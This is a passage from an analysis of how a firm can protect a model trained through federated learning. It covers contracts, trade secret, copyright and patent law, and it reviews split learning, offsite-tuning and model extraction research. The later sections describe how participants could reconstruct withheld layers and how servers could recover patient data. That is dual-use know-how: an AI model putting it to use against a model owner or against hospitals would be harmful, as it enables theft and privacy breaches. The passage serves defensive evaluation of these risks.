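| Secure aggregation with masks | Each participant's update | The aggregator and other participants | Yes |
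| Homomorphic encryption, key shared by participants | Updates and the global model | The aggregator and outsiders | Yes, it decrypts the model |
| Homomorphic encryption, key divided among participants | Each participant's update | The aggregator and any group without enough pieces of the key | Yes, after joint decryption |
| Homomorphic encryption, key held by a third party | Updates and the encrypted result | The aggregator and other participants | Yes, from the third party |
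| Differential privacy | The influence of one record, or one participant's data | Everyone who sees the protected release | Yes, with noise |
| TEE at the aggregator only | Each participant's update | The aggregator's operator | Yes |
| Data-protection law | Permitted uses of personal data | Organisations that handle it | Yes |

Encryption can keep the model from the aggregator if only the participants can decrypt it. With masks, the aggregator obtains the sum of the updates, and so the model. Encryption would therefore suit drug companies that own a model jointly and hire another firm to run the aggregator, because the companies are all supposed to have the parameters and the hired firm may not be. An intruder who broke into that firm's server would find only encrypted files. Differential privacy limits the harm to patients if a copy of the model leaks. A firm may also have to use such tools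 if hospitals won't send updates without them.

### Hidden updates and free-riders

Hiding the updates makes free-riders harder to catch. If C skips the training and makes up its 1, the aggregator still sees only a total of 12. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't check what participants submit, so a participant could send double its real values unnoticed. In 2017, even a single cryptographic proof that an input lay within the permitted range would have taken more resources than the whole protocol. Even with such a proof, a free-rider could easily invent numbers within that range.

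*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses privacy attacks to find out which participants have trained. In one version, the aggregator sends participants a small set of examples, 100 by default, to train on together with their own data. It then checks each update with a membership inference attack, which tests whether a model has seen particular examples. An update with no trace of the examples suggests that the participant didn't train. Another version estimates the mix of labels in each participant's data. Both versions depend on leaks that secure aggregation is meant to prevent, and both require the aggregator to inspect individual updates, as Nakamura's detector does.

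Recasens and colleagues suggest two compromises. Participants can add noise to their own updates, which weakens the attacks, although the label-based version still worked in their tests. Or one server can handle participants' identities and another their updates, so that the server checking for fakes doesn't know who sent each update. Someone would still have to match identities to updates before expelling anybody. A TEE at the aggregator might be simpler, because code inside it could examine every update and report only the suspicious ones to the firm.

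Hidden updates make free-riders harder to catch. This matters more to a federation whose members receive the model in return for their work than to a firm that mainly fears theft, because catching free-riders does little to prevent theft. Encryption can also make the model harder to protect, because embedding a watermark is harder when the aggregator has access only to encrypted parameters.

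## Settling ownership and permitted use before training

Since privacy tools leave each hospital with a readable copy of the model, the firm has to rely on what the hospitals have agreed to do with it. Rieke and colleagues distinguish trusted federations, whose members have all signed an enforceable collaboration agreement, from federations too large for that to be practical. They expect trusted federations to need fewer technical defences, because the agreement removes many of the motives for misbehaving. A contract can specify whether copying the model is a breach and what the firm can demand if it finds out, though it can't prevent a hospital from copying the file.

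Federated learning has no ownership rules of its own. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, in *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics* (2025), describe it as a technical solution that does not change the parties' legal rights and responsibilities, so the members have to agree on how to assign intellectual property. In *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), the law firm Goodwin uses Lilly TuneLab as its example of a federated deal. Goodwin asks who owns the improvements that partners make to the model by training it, and what rights a partner keeps if its data has visibly shaped the result. It finds no established answers, so the parties have to settle both questions in each agreement.

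### Who owns the starting model and the trained one

Lawyers usually divide the property in a joint project into background, which each party brings, and foreground (also called results), which the project produces. In the ten-hospital example, the firm's commercial model and the hospitals' scans are background, and the model after 50 rounds is foreground.

The AISB Network, whose members own the parameters they train together, separates background from foreground intellectual property in its contracts, according to Apheris. The starting model was easy to deal with in the network's first initiative because OpenFold3 is public. But Apheris also allows initiatives to start from a private provider's model. The members' new parameters would then be adjusted versions of the provider's, so the contract would have to include a lasting licence to the starting model. Otherwise, the members might own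 a model they had no right to run.

MELLODDY, an earlier federation of ten drug companies, trained a shared model of how chemical compounds bind to proteins. It used multi-task learning, in which participants may train only some of the parameters together (Rieke et al.). An agreement for such a project must cover the shared parameters and each company's private ones separately. MELLODDY's partners do not appear to have published their ownership terms, but a template for comparable projects is public.

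The *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2025), from the European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, is a template for projects in the Innovative Health Initiative, a research partnership between the industry and the EU. Under the template, each party keeps its background and owns the results it generates. Parties own a result jointly if they generated it together and can't establish who contributed what, or can't separate the contributions to protect them.

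Federated averaging fits that description well. A hospital's update in round 2 starts from the average of everyone's work in round 1, so after 50 rounds the contributions are thoroughly mixed. With secure aggregation, nobody has a record of the individual updates. The hospitals would therefore probably own the trained model jointly, and the firm might have to argue that running the aggregator made it a co-owner.

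Joint ownership could be costly for the firm. The template lets every joint owner use the result for research without telling the others. For commercial use, it offers two options:

- Each owner may exploit the result and license it to outsiders, after giving 45 days' notice and agreeing on fair compensation for the other owners.
- Each owner may exploit the result without notice or payment, but may license it only to affiliates and to others who work on its behalf and for its benefit.

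Under the first option, a hospital could license the trained model to the firm's competitor. The firm would do better with another optional clause in the template, which transfers specified results to one named party as soon as they exist. The hospitals would presumably want something in return, such as a free licence to use the finished product.

The template can also grant wider rights to the starting model than the firm intends. Each party lists its background in an appendix, and the other parties get access rights to everything listed. During the project, these rights are free and cover only the project's work. Afterwards, the other parties may use the background as far as they need it for research on their own results. These rights are worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable, so a hospital that co-owned the trained model might have a permanent right to use the firm's original product in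 research. This is reasonable among partners who share their work, but a firm training its own product should negotiate narrower terms.

### What participants may do with their copies

The table gives example terms that would suit the firm and others that would suit drug companies that jointly own a model. The hospitals would probably bargain over several of them.

| Decision | Firm that owns a scan-reading model | Drug companies that own a model jointly |
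|---|---|---|
| Running the model | For training only, unless the hospital also has a product licence | In each member's own research and development |
| Fine-tuning | Only with written permission | Allowed; each member owns its own version |
| Training another model on its outputs | Forbidden | Allowed inside the company |
| Sublicensing | Forbidden | Only to contractors working for the member |
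| Later versions | The firm owns them | The members who trained them own them |
| Leaving early | Delete every version and confirm in writing | Keep versions received so far, unless the member broke the agreement |
| Audit | Access logs, deletion certificates, an independent inspector | The same, for all members |
| Breach | Immediate loss of rights, a court order, agreed damages | The same, with a rule on which members may sue |

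Fine-tuning needs its own clause because the resulting model combines both sides' property. If a hospital adapts the firm's model to its own scanners, the new model contains the firm's work and is shaped by the hospital's patient data. Goodwin advises parties to settle what happens to such a model when the agreement ends. One solution is for the hospital to train a small set of add-on parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. The hospital could then keep the add-on and delete the original, although the add-on would be of little use without a licence to the original.

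Training a new model on another model's outputs is called distillation. *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports on a dispute about whether distillation is illegal, which followed White House allegations that Chinese firms were using it to gain an edge. An owner can forbid distillation with one sentence in the contract, and should do so rather than leave the question to a court. The sentence should cover outputs from the hospital's local copy and any online service, for every version of the model, including those sent during training.

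The terms for leaving must cover both what a departing member keeps and what the firm keeps. Under EFPIA's template, members who leave in the ordinary way keep the access rights they have built up, while members expelled for a breach lose theirs immediately. A departing hospital may also want its contribution back, but deleting its files would not remove their influence from the model's parameters, as Goodwin points out. The hospitals should therefore agree in advance that the firm may keep and sell a model trained partly on a former member's scans.

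Confidentiality clauses often expire too early to protect a model. EFPIA's template suggests that they last for the project and seven years afterwards. After that, a hospital could publish the parameters without breaking the clause, even if the firm was still selling a product built on them. The firm could make the duty of confidentiality last as long as the parameters remain secret. The firm should also name the model in any ban on reverse engineering. The template's ban covers "Materials" that one party transfers to another, and its drafters probably had physical samples in mind, since the surrounding clauses forbid giving the Materials to humans or using animals treated with them as food.

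Audit is the hardest of these terms to make effective. Without administrator access, an inspector may see only the logs and folders the hospital chooses to show. A certificate of deletion doesn't prove that every backup is gone, but it makes someone at the hospital responsible for checking, and a false certificate would help the firm in court.

### Trade secrets

Some protection exists even if a contract is incomplete. A trade secret is valuable information that its holder keeps secret, and the holder doesn't have to register it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets rules that EU countries put into their own laws. Its definition has three conditions:

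- The information is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

The US counterpart, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is part of the federal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It likewise requires "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret and economic value that comes from secrecy. Learned parameters, such as those the drug companies trained for OpenFold3, can meet these definitions, but OpenFold3's architecture can't because it is public.

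Which steps count as reasonable to keep a model secret depends on the case. The US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, recommends combining technical controls, such as encryption and monitoring, with staff procedures and contracts. Sending the model to ten hospitals doesn't by itself end its secrecy if all ten have promised to protect it. But if the firm sends it without confidentiality terms, a hospital can argue that the firm never took reasonable steps. The firm should therefore have every hospital sign those terms before round 1, when it sends out its commercial model.

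Both laws restrict people who received a secret honestly. Under the directive, using or disclosing a secret is unlawful if it breaches a confidentiality agreement or a duty to limit the secret's use. The US Act also covers someone who uses a secret acquired in circumstances that created such a duty. A hospital that received the model for training and then sold it would fall under either rule, even though the firm had sent it the model willingly. A buyer would also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the hospital had no right to sell the model.

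The directive could plausibly cover even a distilled model that shares no parameters with the original, because it defines infringing goods as those whose design, functioning or production "significantly benefits" from an unlawfully used secret.

If the firm wins in the EU, a court can order the hospital to stop using the model, destroy the files and recall products that depend on it. A US court can award the firm's losses plus the hospital's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that amount on top. In the United States, the firm must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. EU countries set their own limits, of up to six years.

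One participant's leak can also weaken the firm's protection against the others. If hospital A posts the parameters online and they become generally known, hospital B can ask an EU court to lift an order against using them, because B didn't cause the leak. The firm could still claim damages from A, but A may not be able to pay what the model was worth. Depending on its wording, a contract with B could still prevent B from using the parameters, which is a reason to forbid unauthorised use directly as well as to require secrecy.

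When a model is jointly owned, it may be unclear who can bring such a case. The directive gives rights to whoever lawfully controls the secret, while the US Act defines an owner as someone who holds title to the secret or a licence in it. Several members of a consortium might qualify, so their agreement should state who can sue and who pays for it.

### When reverse engineering is lawful

Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by studying it. For a model, this could mean reconstructing the architecture from tensor shapes, extracting training data or distilling a substitute from outputs. A hospital that already has the parameters doesn't need reverse engineering to copy the model, but could use it to learn things the firm hadn't disclosed.

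Article 3 of the directive permits a person to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available, or one lawfully in their possession if they are "free from any legally valid duty to limit the acquisition" of the secret. The directive's introduction states that reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that other laws may limit such agreements.

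Under the US Act, improper means of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but the term "does not include reverse engineering". Unlike the directive's, this exclusion has no explicit exception for contracts. Goodwin advises that trade secret law doesn't protect a model against reverse engineering unless a contract explicitly prohibits it. With a ban alone, a US court might still have to decide whether breaking it was misappropriation or only breach of contract. The agreement should therefore forbid reverse engineering and require the hospital to keep secret anything it learns by examining the model, and to use it only for training.

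This matters more in federated learning than when a company sells online access to a model, because the hospital lawfully possesses the file the firm sent it. If the agreement doesn't limit how the hospital may use the model, the hospital is close to the case that Article 3 describes, and may be free to test the model on a million scans and train a competing model on the outputs.

A hospital that copied the file can't excuse itself by showing that it could have worked out the contents lawfully. The US Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains that what counts is how the defendant actually got the secret.

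### Copyright in the parameters

Copyright would be useful to the firm because it doesn't depend on secrecy and binds people who never signed a contract. The firm very likely owns the copyright in the training code its programmers wrote. But a thief can load the parameters with different code that builds the same architecture, so the question is whether copyright covers the parameters themselves.

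US copyright requires a human author, and training produces a model's parameters automatically, so Chambers considers the parameters unlikely to qualify. It reports that by mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in them. A model's structure is also unlikely to qualify, because copyright protects expression and not ideas or methods, but it can protect diagrams and documents that describe the structure.

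Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers the argument for copyright in model weights under EU law. Like weights, compiled software is a long series of numbers that people can't read, and copyright covers it. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the settings, so they might control training closely enough to count as authors. But they can't predict the weights that training will produce, so they have less control over them than a programmer has over code.

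According to Wolters Kluwer, the objection that parameters are purely functional is harder to answer. The EU's Court of Justice has held that expression is not original if its technical function dictates it. A partial reply is that training the same network from different random starting values produces different parameters that may work equally well, so function alone doesn't dictate each number. But these differences come largely from chance, which doesn't help show that a person created them. Overall, the case against copyright looks stronger, so an owner shouldn't rely on copyright protection.

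The EU's separate database right does not require authorship. It protects collections of independent data in which an EU-based maker has invested substantially. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment, such as retraining, could start a new term. Wolters Kluwer argues that a parameter file could qualify, since the Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

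The argument that the database right protects a model's parameters has two weak points. The court counts investment in collecting existing data but not in creating new data, and training seems to create the parameters. Wolters Kluwer replies that training organises information already present in the training data. It is also doubtful that the parameters are independent, because a single parameter means little outside its network. The database right is worth mentioning in a claim against a European hospital, but it is too uncertain to replace a contract. The United States has no equivalent right.

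### What patents can cover

A patent can stop others from using an invention even if they developed it independently or reverse engineered it, which trade secret law can't do. A patent won't cover the model's parameters, because US courts don't treat numbers alone as a patentable kind of invention. A new training method or a system built on a new architecture may qualify.

According to Chambers, the US appeals court for patents ruled in *Recentive Analytics v Fox* that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent unless it improves the machine learning itself. If the firm has only trained a standard image network on scans, it is unlikely to get a valid patent. The patent office has since become more receptive. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), it rejected a blanket exclusion of AI inventions and told examiners to look for technical improvements. A firm that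 had invented a better way to train across different scanners would be more likely to get a patent.

The invention must also be new and not obvious. The same appeals court upheld a finding that using machine learning to detect irregular heartbeats was obvious, because earlier publications had described its use on heart recordings.

To get a patent, the firm has to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the invention. Developers commonly patent specific technical improvements and keep the parameters and training data secret. This also suits a federation, since participants will see much of the method in the training code anyway. But the firm should file its application before it shares the code with anyone not bound by confidentiality terms, because public disclosure can bar it from getting the patent.

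### Other people's works inside a model

Many recent court cases about AI and copyright concern the rights of people whose works developers used for training. In *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, both decided in June 2025, US district courts found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, another court rejected fair use for a tool that competed directly with the source of its training material. None of these rulings gives a developer copyright in its parameters.

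A related dispute is whether the finished parameters can be an unlawful copy of someone's work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that US law doesn't directly settle this, but that a work could count as fixed in the parameters if people can reliably reproduce it from them. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that it is enough if some technical method can recover the work, even if filters hide it from ordinary users. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) replies that reconstructing training data doesn't necessarily show that the model contains a copy. Because of a July 2026 ruling by the Munich I Regional Court in a case involving the music generator Suno, *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) urges developers to check model files for this risk.

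If a court found that the model contained a copy of a copyrighted work, the work's author would have a claim about that work but wouldn't become the owner of the model. This could still be a serious problem for a federation, because the aggregator sends the model to every participant in every round and might infringe each time. Participants should ask the model's owner to guarantee that it had the right to use its original training data, and the owner should ask them for the same guarantee about their own data.

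### A hospital that keeps its copy after leaving

Suppose one of the ten hospitals withdraws after round 20. It has received 20 versions of the scan-reading model, and it keeps the last one and uses it to read scans.

If the agreement allowed the hospital to use the file only for training and required it to delete the file on leaving, the firm has a good case. The hospital broke the contract by keeping the file. Its later use of the file was also unlawful under both trade secret laws, because it breached a duty to limit use. The firm could seek damages and a court order to stop the use.

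The deletion clause matters even if the hospital never opens the file again, because both laws mainly prohibit unlawful acquisition, use and disclosure. The hospital acquired the file with permission, and a copy forgotten on a backup disk is neither in use nor disclosed. Without the clause, the firm might have no claim until the hospital used the copy or passed it on.

Under terms like those in EFPIA's template, a hospital that left in good standing would instead keep the access rights it had built up, and could go on using the model for research that those rights covered. It might also jointly own the version from round 20. Using the model to read patients' scans would probably not count as research, so whether the hospital could do that would depend on the terms for commercial use. If the consortium had expelled the hospital for a breach, the hospital's access rights would have ended at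 once.

If the hospital signed a confidentiality agreement that didn't cover how it could use the model or what would happen when it left the federation, it could argue that using the model internally to read scans discloses nothing. The firm would answer that it shared the model only for training and that the hospital knew this. Either side could win, and the dispute would probably cost more than drafting the missing terms.

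Without an agreement, the hospital is in a strong position. The firm could claim that the circumstances created a duty of confidence, since both laws recognise such duties without a written contract. But it would have to explain why it sent its product to ten organisations without asking any of them to keep it secret. Copyright would protect the firm's code but probably not the parameters, and a patent would help only if the firm had one covering what the hospital was doing. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes contract drafting as the last real line of defence for parameters, and the firm would have started training without it.

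## Withholding part of the model from participants

An owner can prevent participants from directly copying part of a model by never sending it to them, whereas a contract can only make them liable for copying it. The owner can keep part of the network on its own server, give participants a weakened version to train with, or keep the whole model and only answer queries. Participants then hold less than in ordinary federated averaging, but they may be able to use what the owner sends them for training to build a substitute for the missing part. Researchers call this model extraction.

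### Split federated learning

Split learning cuts the network between two layers. Each participant runs the layers before the cut, and the server runs the layers after it. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which many participants train at once. In a network with $L$ layers, the server keeps the last $N$. For a batch of scans $x$ with diagnoses $y$, one training step goes as follows.

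1. The hospital runs the scans through its own $L-N$ layers, $C$, and gets the activations $h = C(x)$, the intermediate values at the cut. It sends $h$ and $y$ to the server.
2. The server runs $h$ through its $N$ layers, $S$, and compares the prediction $S(h)$ with $y$ to get the error $\ell$.
3. The server works backwards through its layers and updates their parameters. It also calculates the gradient $\nabla_h \ell$, which shows how the error would change if each activation moved slightly, and sends this to the hospital.
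4. The hospital continues the calculation backwards through its own layers and updates them.

After each pass through the data, the server averages the hospitals' early layers, as in federated averaging, and sends them the result. The hospitals therefore send activations, diagnoses and early layers to the server, and receive gradients and averaged early layers. They do not share their scans or receive the last $N$ layers, which the firm keeps.

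The server doesn't need to send its predictions back to participants, and Li and colleagues advise against doing so. When they let participants in their tests see predictions, older extraction attacks worked even if the server kept most of the model's layers.

Some hospitals may not want to send diagnoses either. They could also run the last few layers, as participants do in a design for language models in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025). The diagnoses can then stay at the hospital, but the hospital sees every prediction.

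Split learning also needs a connection for every batch. When Shi and colleagues used it to train OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on four datasets, it transferred between 13 and 326 GB of data. Offsite-tuning, which sends participants what they need to train on their own, transferred 3.5 GB.

### Offsite-tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) divides a model into an adapter $A$, which consists of the few layers that participants will train, and the remainder $E$. The owner and a participant then take these steps.

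1. The owner compresses $E$ into a smaller and less accurate emulator, $E^*$. The simplest method is to drop layers at regular intervals. The owner can then train the emulator to reproduce the outputs of $E$ more closely.
2. The participant receives $A$ and $E^*$. It trains the adapter on its own data and leaves the emulator unchanged.
3. The participant returns the trained adapter, $A'$, and the owner plugs it into the full model to get $[A', E]$.

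For GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, the adapter was the first two and last two layers, and the emulator replaced the other 44 layers with 16.

The emulator has to resemble the missing layers closely enough to push the adapter in roughly the right direction. But if it resembles them too closely, the participant can use the emulator and has no reason to come back for the full model. Xiao and colleagues therefore set three conditions, where $P$ is performance on the participant's task:

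$$P([A, E]) < P([A', E])$$
$$P([A', E^*]) < P([A', E])$$
$$P([A', E]) \approx P(\text{full fine-tuning})$$

The first condition means that training improved the owner's model. The second means that the owner's model is better than the one the participant can keep. The third means that the owner loses little by not training the full model directly on the data.

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) builds the emulator more selectively. It estimates how much each layer matters, replaces the less important ones with small trained networks, and simplifies the attention parts of the remaining layers. The table gives the paper's average accuracy figures, in per cent, on eight question-answering tests.

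| Model and method | Original model | Participant's tuned emulator | Owner's model with adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, Offsite-Tuning | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| GPT2-XL, ScaleOT | 41.9 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, Offsite-Tuning | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, ScaleOT | 42.5 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

All four rows satisfy the conditions, but the owner's advantage over the participant is only 2.4 to 4.3 points. The tuned emulator also beats the owner's original model by 3 to 4 points, so a participant that cares only about these tasks might be content with the emulator. The advantage was larger with ScaleOT on a bigger model, LLaMA-7B, where the owner reached 58.2% and the participant 49.8%.

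An owner can widen the gap between its own model and the participant's emulator by making the emulator worse, but this usually makes the owner's model somewhat worse too. Without the simplified attention, ScaleOT brought the owner's GPT2-XL to 50.1%, but the participant's emulator was nearly as good, at 48.5%. *GradOT* (2025) compresses the model using a formula with an adjustable weight for this trade-off.

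The results for image models are more worrying for the firm with the scan-reading model. Xiao and colleagues tested two image models of about a billion parameters on six datasets each, and the tuned emulator came within one point of the owner's model every time. They suggest that large and small models differ little on these datasets. If the same is true of the firm's scans, each hospital could keep an emulator almost as good as the product.

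A gap in accuracy also doesn't show how much of the model the owner has given away. OPT-6.7B has 32 layers. Xiao and colleagues used four as adapters and kept 18 of the 28 middle layers for the emulator, so a participant would receive 22 of the original layers. The participant could try to train replacements for the other ten, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether someone could reconstruct the full model. Two years later, Shi and colleagues also left this risk for future work and only counted the layers that the owner shares.

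### Black-box tuning

In black-box tuning, the owner keeps the parameters and the participant trains a small add-on from the model's outputs. Kim, Kim and Bak (2023), in *PEMA*, come close to this with a method they tested on translation. The participant sends an English sentence to the owner. For each word of the translation, the owner returns its model's probabilities for the next word and a context representation, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The participant pairs these representations with the correct German words, which it keeps to itself, and trains the add-on to predict them. When translating new text, it blends the two sets of probabilities:

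$$P = \lambda P_{\text{add-on}} + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{owner}}$$

The owner also has to hand over the model's last layer, which turns representations into word probabilities, so the method isn't purely black-box.

This suits a company that wants to customise someone else's hosted model, but it works poorly for the scan-reading firm. Hospitals would have to send the firm their scans, and the firm's own model would not improve unless the hospitals also shared their add-ons.

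Participants can also use the owner's answers for distillation. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, Ahamed, Roy and Banerjee (2025) copied image classifiers trained with NVFlare by querying them. The accuracy of the copy depended closely on the number of queries, so limiting queries is worthwhile.

### Federated offsite-tuning for language models

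Offsite-tuning also works with several participants, if the aggregator combines their adapters before the owner inserts them into the model. However, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FedProxy*, found that this can be much less accurate than fine-tuning the full model on pooled data. They tested LLaMA2-7B on four language-understanding tasks, using an emulator half the model's size. One federated version, FedOT, raised accuracy from 54.9% to only 58.3%, while full fine-tuning reached 88.6%. The gap was smaller for Mistral-7B.

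FedProxy has participants train the whole compressed model, called a proxy, instead of a few adapter layers. The proxy consists of layers from the full model, so the owner can copy the trained layers back into their original places. This raised the owner's model to 80.4% on the same tasks.

But the participants' own tuned proxy scored 86.0%, which violates the second of Xiao and colleagues' conditions. For these tasks, a participant would do better to keep the proxy than to use the owner's model. The condition held on question answering, where the proxy scored 42.6% and the owner's model 59.4%.

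Fan and colleagues argue that the proxy poses little risk because, before training, it scores well below the original model. This is the wrong comparison for an owner worried about theft, since a participant would keep the trained proxy. They also say their protection reduces exposure in practice but has no formal guarantee.

### Why returned gradients reveal the withheld layers

In split learning, the gradient that the server returns depends on the parameters the firm is trying to hide. Suppose the server keeps a single layer, which calculates a score from two activations, $s = 3h_1 - 2h_2$, and measures the error as $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2$. The gradient is

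$$\nabla_h \ell = (s-y)\,(3, -2)$$

A hospital sends the activations (2, 1), which give a score of 4. It gets back (12, −8) if it labels them 0, and (9, −6) if it sends them again with the label 1. Subtracting the second result from the first gives (3, −2), the hidden parameters.

Exact recovery soon becomes impossible as the server keeps more layers. Even when it keeps two, gradients alone leave some signs undetermined. But each gradient still shows which direction of change in the activations would reduce the loss, and an attacker can train a substitute for the withheld layers that responds in the same way or use the gradients to create training examples.

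### The 2023 extraction experiments

Li and colleagues tested such attacks on VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier with 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker was a participant in a federation fine-tuning the finished model. The attacker knew the early layers and could send 100,000 gradient queries, but never saw a prediction. The table shows the accuracy of the best substitute.

| What the attacker had | 2 layers withheld | 5 layers withheld | 8 layers withheld |
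|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers and gradients, no original training images | 92.0% | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| Early layers and 1,000 original images | 92.1% | 90.8% | 71.3% |
| 1,000 original images only | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

In one attack, the attacker had no original images and started from random noise with a label such as "cat". The attacker used the gradients to change the noise until the server's layers produced a low error, repeated this for every class, and trained a substitute on the resulting images. The best attack against five withheld layers trained a second network to generate such images.

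The strongest attack on five withheld layers was much simpler. It attached new, randomly initialized layers to the early layers and trained them on the 1,000 images, without using the gradients. With eight layers withheld, this took about five minutes on one graphics card. Hospitals have real scans, so the firm should worry about this attack most, and restricting gradients would not stop it.

Keeping the design of the withheld layers secret would not help much either. The simple attack still reached between 90.1% and 90.8% when the attacker's substitute had one more layer, one fewer, or wider or narrower layers.

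An attacker can also use a good substitute to prepare adversarial inputs. Inputs prepared on the substitute made the owner's model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer every time when five layers were withheld, and 34% of the time when eight were. Withholding part of a model from hospitals therefore protects against such attacks only if they can't rebuild that part.

These experiments used small images and an old network, and the attacks were less successful in other cases. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the simple attack ended more than 20 points below the original, and ResNet-20, a more modern design, was harder to steal than VGG-11. A scan-reading model may have only five possible answers but much more complicated images, so the firm can't tell from these results how hard its own model would be to steal.

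### Stronger attacks since then

The 2023 study found one apparent defense, which was for the federation to train the model from scratch. The server's layers then kept changing, so gradients from earlier rounds no longer matched the finished model. In that setting, attacks without original images reached at most 40% against five withheld layers.

*EMGAN*, a 2024 follow-up by Li, Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the first study, largely overcame this obstacle. The attacker trains a substitute alongside the real model from the first round, rotating between ten image generators to vary its examples. Without any original images, the substitute reached 81.3%, against 45.5% for the best earlier method in the same test. With 50 images it reached 83.7%, about six points below the owner's model.

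*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) confirms the problem for language models. It studies a provider that adds a small set of secret parameters, a LoRA adapter, to a public model and trains them on a customer's data. The customer tries to copy the adapter from what the training protocol returns. In a test on classifying film reviews, values from inside the model for one batch of 32 examples were enough to build a copy that agreed with the provider's model on 99.2% of new inputs.

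Other protocols returned only the scores for each possible answer, and the copies agreed with the original model about 94% of the time. That figure overstates the leak, because on three of the four tasks a customer who trained a model without the protocol already got up to 92.2% agreement. The leak was clearer on the hardest task, where copies agreed with the original on 83% to 93% of inputs and the customer's own model did so on at most 72%.

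Returning values less often gives little protection, since using the last 100 training steps instead of one raised agreement by at most 2.5 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that a protocol must not show the customer any value that depends on the adapter, so encrypting selected layers would not be enough if the protocol still returned such values. Their attacker has an easier task than one who must rebuild half a network, because everything except the adapter is public. But many owners face this kind of attacker, because products are often built by adding to a public model.

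### Protecting the model at the expense of the data

Withholding eight layers instead of five to protect the firm's model, as the 2023 results seem to suggest, would expose the patients' data. The hospitals would then run only three layers, and the activations they sent would still look a lot like the scans. A curious server can train a network to turn activations back into images, and this works better the fewer layers the hospital runs.

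Shi and colleagues also tried to reconstruct participants' text during split training of OPT-1.3B, and scored between 86 and 94 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Their server followed the rules, but *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes malicious servers that send forged gradients, which gradually train the participant's layers to produce activations that are easier to reverse.

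Li and colleagues tried to make the early layers less useful to a thief. Their defence, L1 regularisation, adds a penalty for large parameters in those layers to the error that training reduces:

$$\ell + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

With five layers withheld and a light penalty ($\lambda = 0.00005$), the accuracy of the owner's model fell from 91.7% to 90.4%, and the copy's fell from 90.2% to 87.5%. With a penalty four times as strong, the owner's fell to 85.0% and the copy's to 76.5%. In both cases the copy lost about twice as much accuracy as the owner's model, but few firms would give up almost seven points of accuracy in a medical product for this protection.

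Artificial images tend to produce unusually low errors, so *EMGAN* proposes a less demanding defence in which the server returns gradients only when a participant's error is above a threshold based on the average. This cut the attack without original images from 81% to 38%, but the attack with a few real images only to 75%. The defence stops working if honest participants also have little data, and it can't stop an attacker who ignores the gradients and trains on real scans.

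A better approach may be to make activations harder to reverse, so that hospitals can safely run fewer layers and the firm can withhold more. Shi and colleagues trained the participant's layers to make their activations less similar to the input, and rounded the values before sending them. These changes lowered the reconstruction scores to between 28 and 41 and reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of the four datasets. The study didn't test whether they also made the withheld layers harder to copy.

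### Choosing a split and testing it

The firm should start with the limit on data exposure, because hospitals won't join if their scans are at risk. *EMGAN* chooses the smallest number of participant layers for which reconstructed images differ from the originals by a mean squared error above a set threshold of 0.025. For VGG-11, this meant six of the 11 layers on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. The firm can make a first estimate of the number of layers with public scans before any hospital joins. It should also have a radiologist look at the reconstructions, since a blurred image with a large average error could still identify a patient.

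The firm can then attack its own model at that split by building several substitutes:

- a baseline trained only on one hospital's scans, with nothing from the firm;
- a model that combines the early layers with new layers trained on the same scans;
- a model that also uses every gradient or other value the server returns, including answers to inputs chosen for the attack;
- the same models trained on the pooled scans of several hospitals.

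The baseline shows what a hospital could achieve without stealing anything. If $a_0$ is the baseline's accuracy, $a_s$ the best substitute's and $a_m$ that of the firm's model, then the share of the firm's advantage that the hospital has recovered is

$$r = \frac{a_s - a_0}{a_m - a_0}$$

In the 2023 study's tests that trained VGG-11 from scratch, an attacker with 5,000 images reached 72.6% on its own, compared with 91.9% for the owner. The table shows how much the early layers added.

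| Layers withheld | Layers each participant runs | Accuracy of the substitute | Share of the owner's advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
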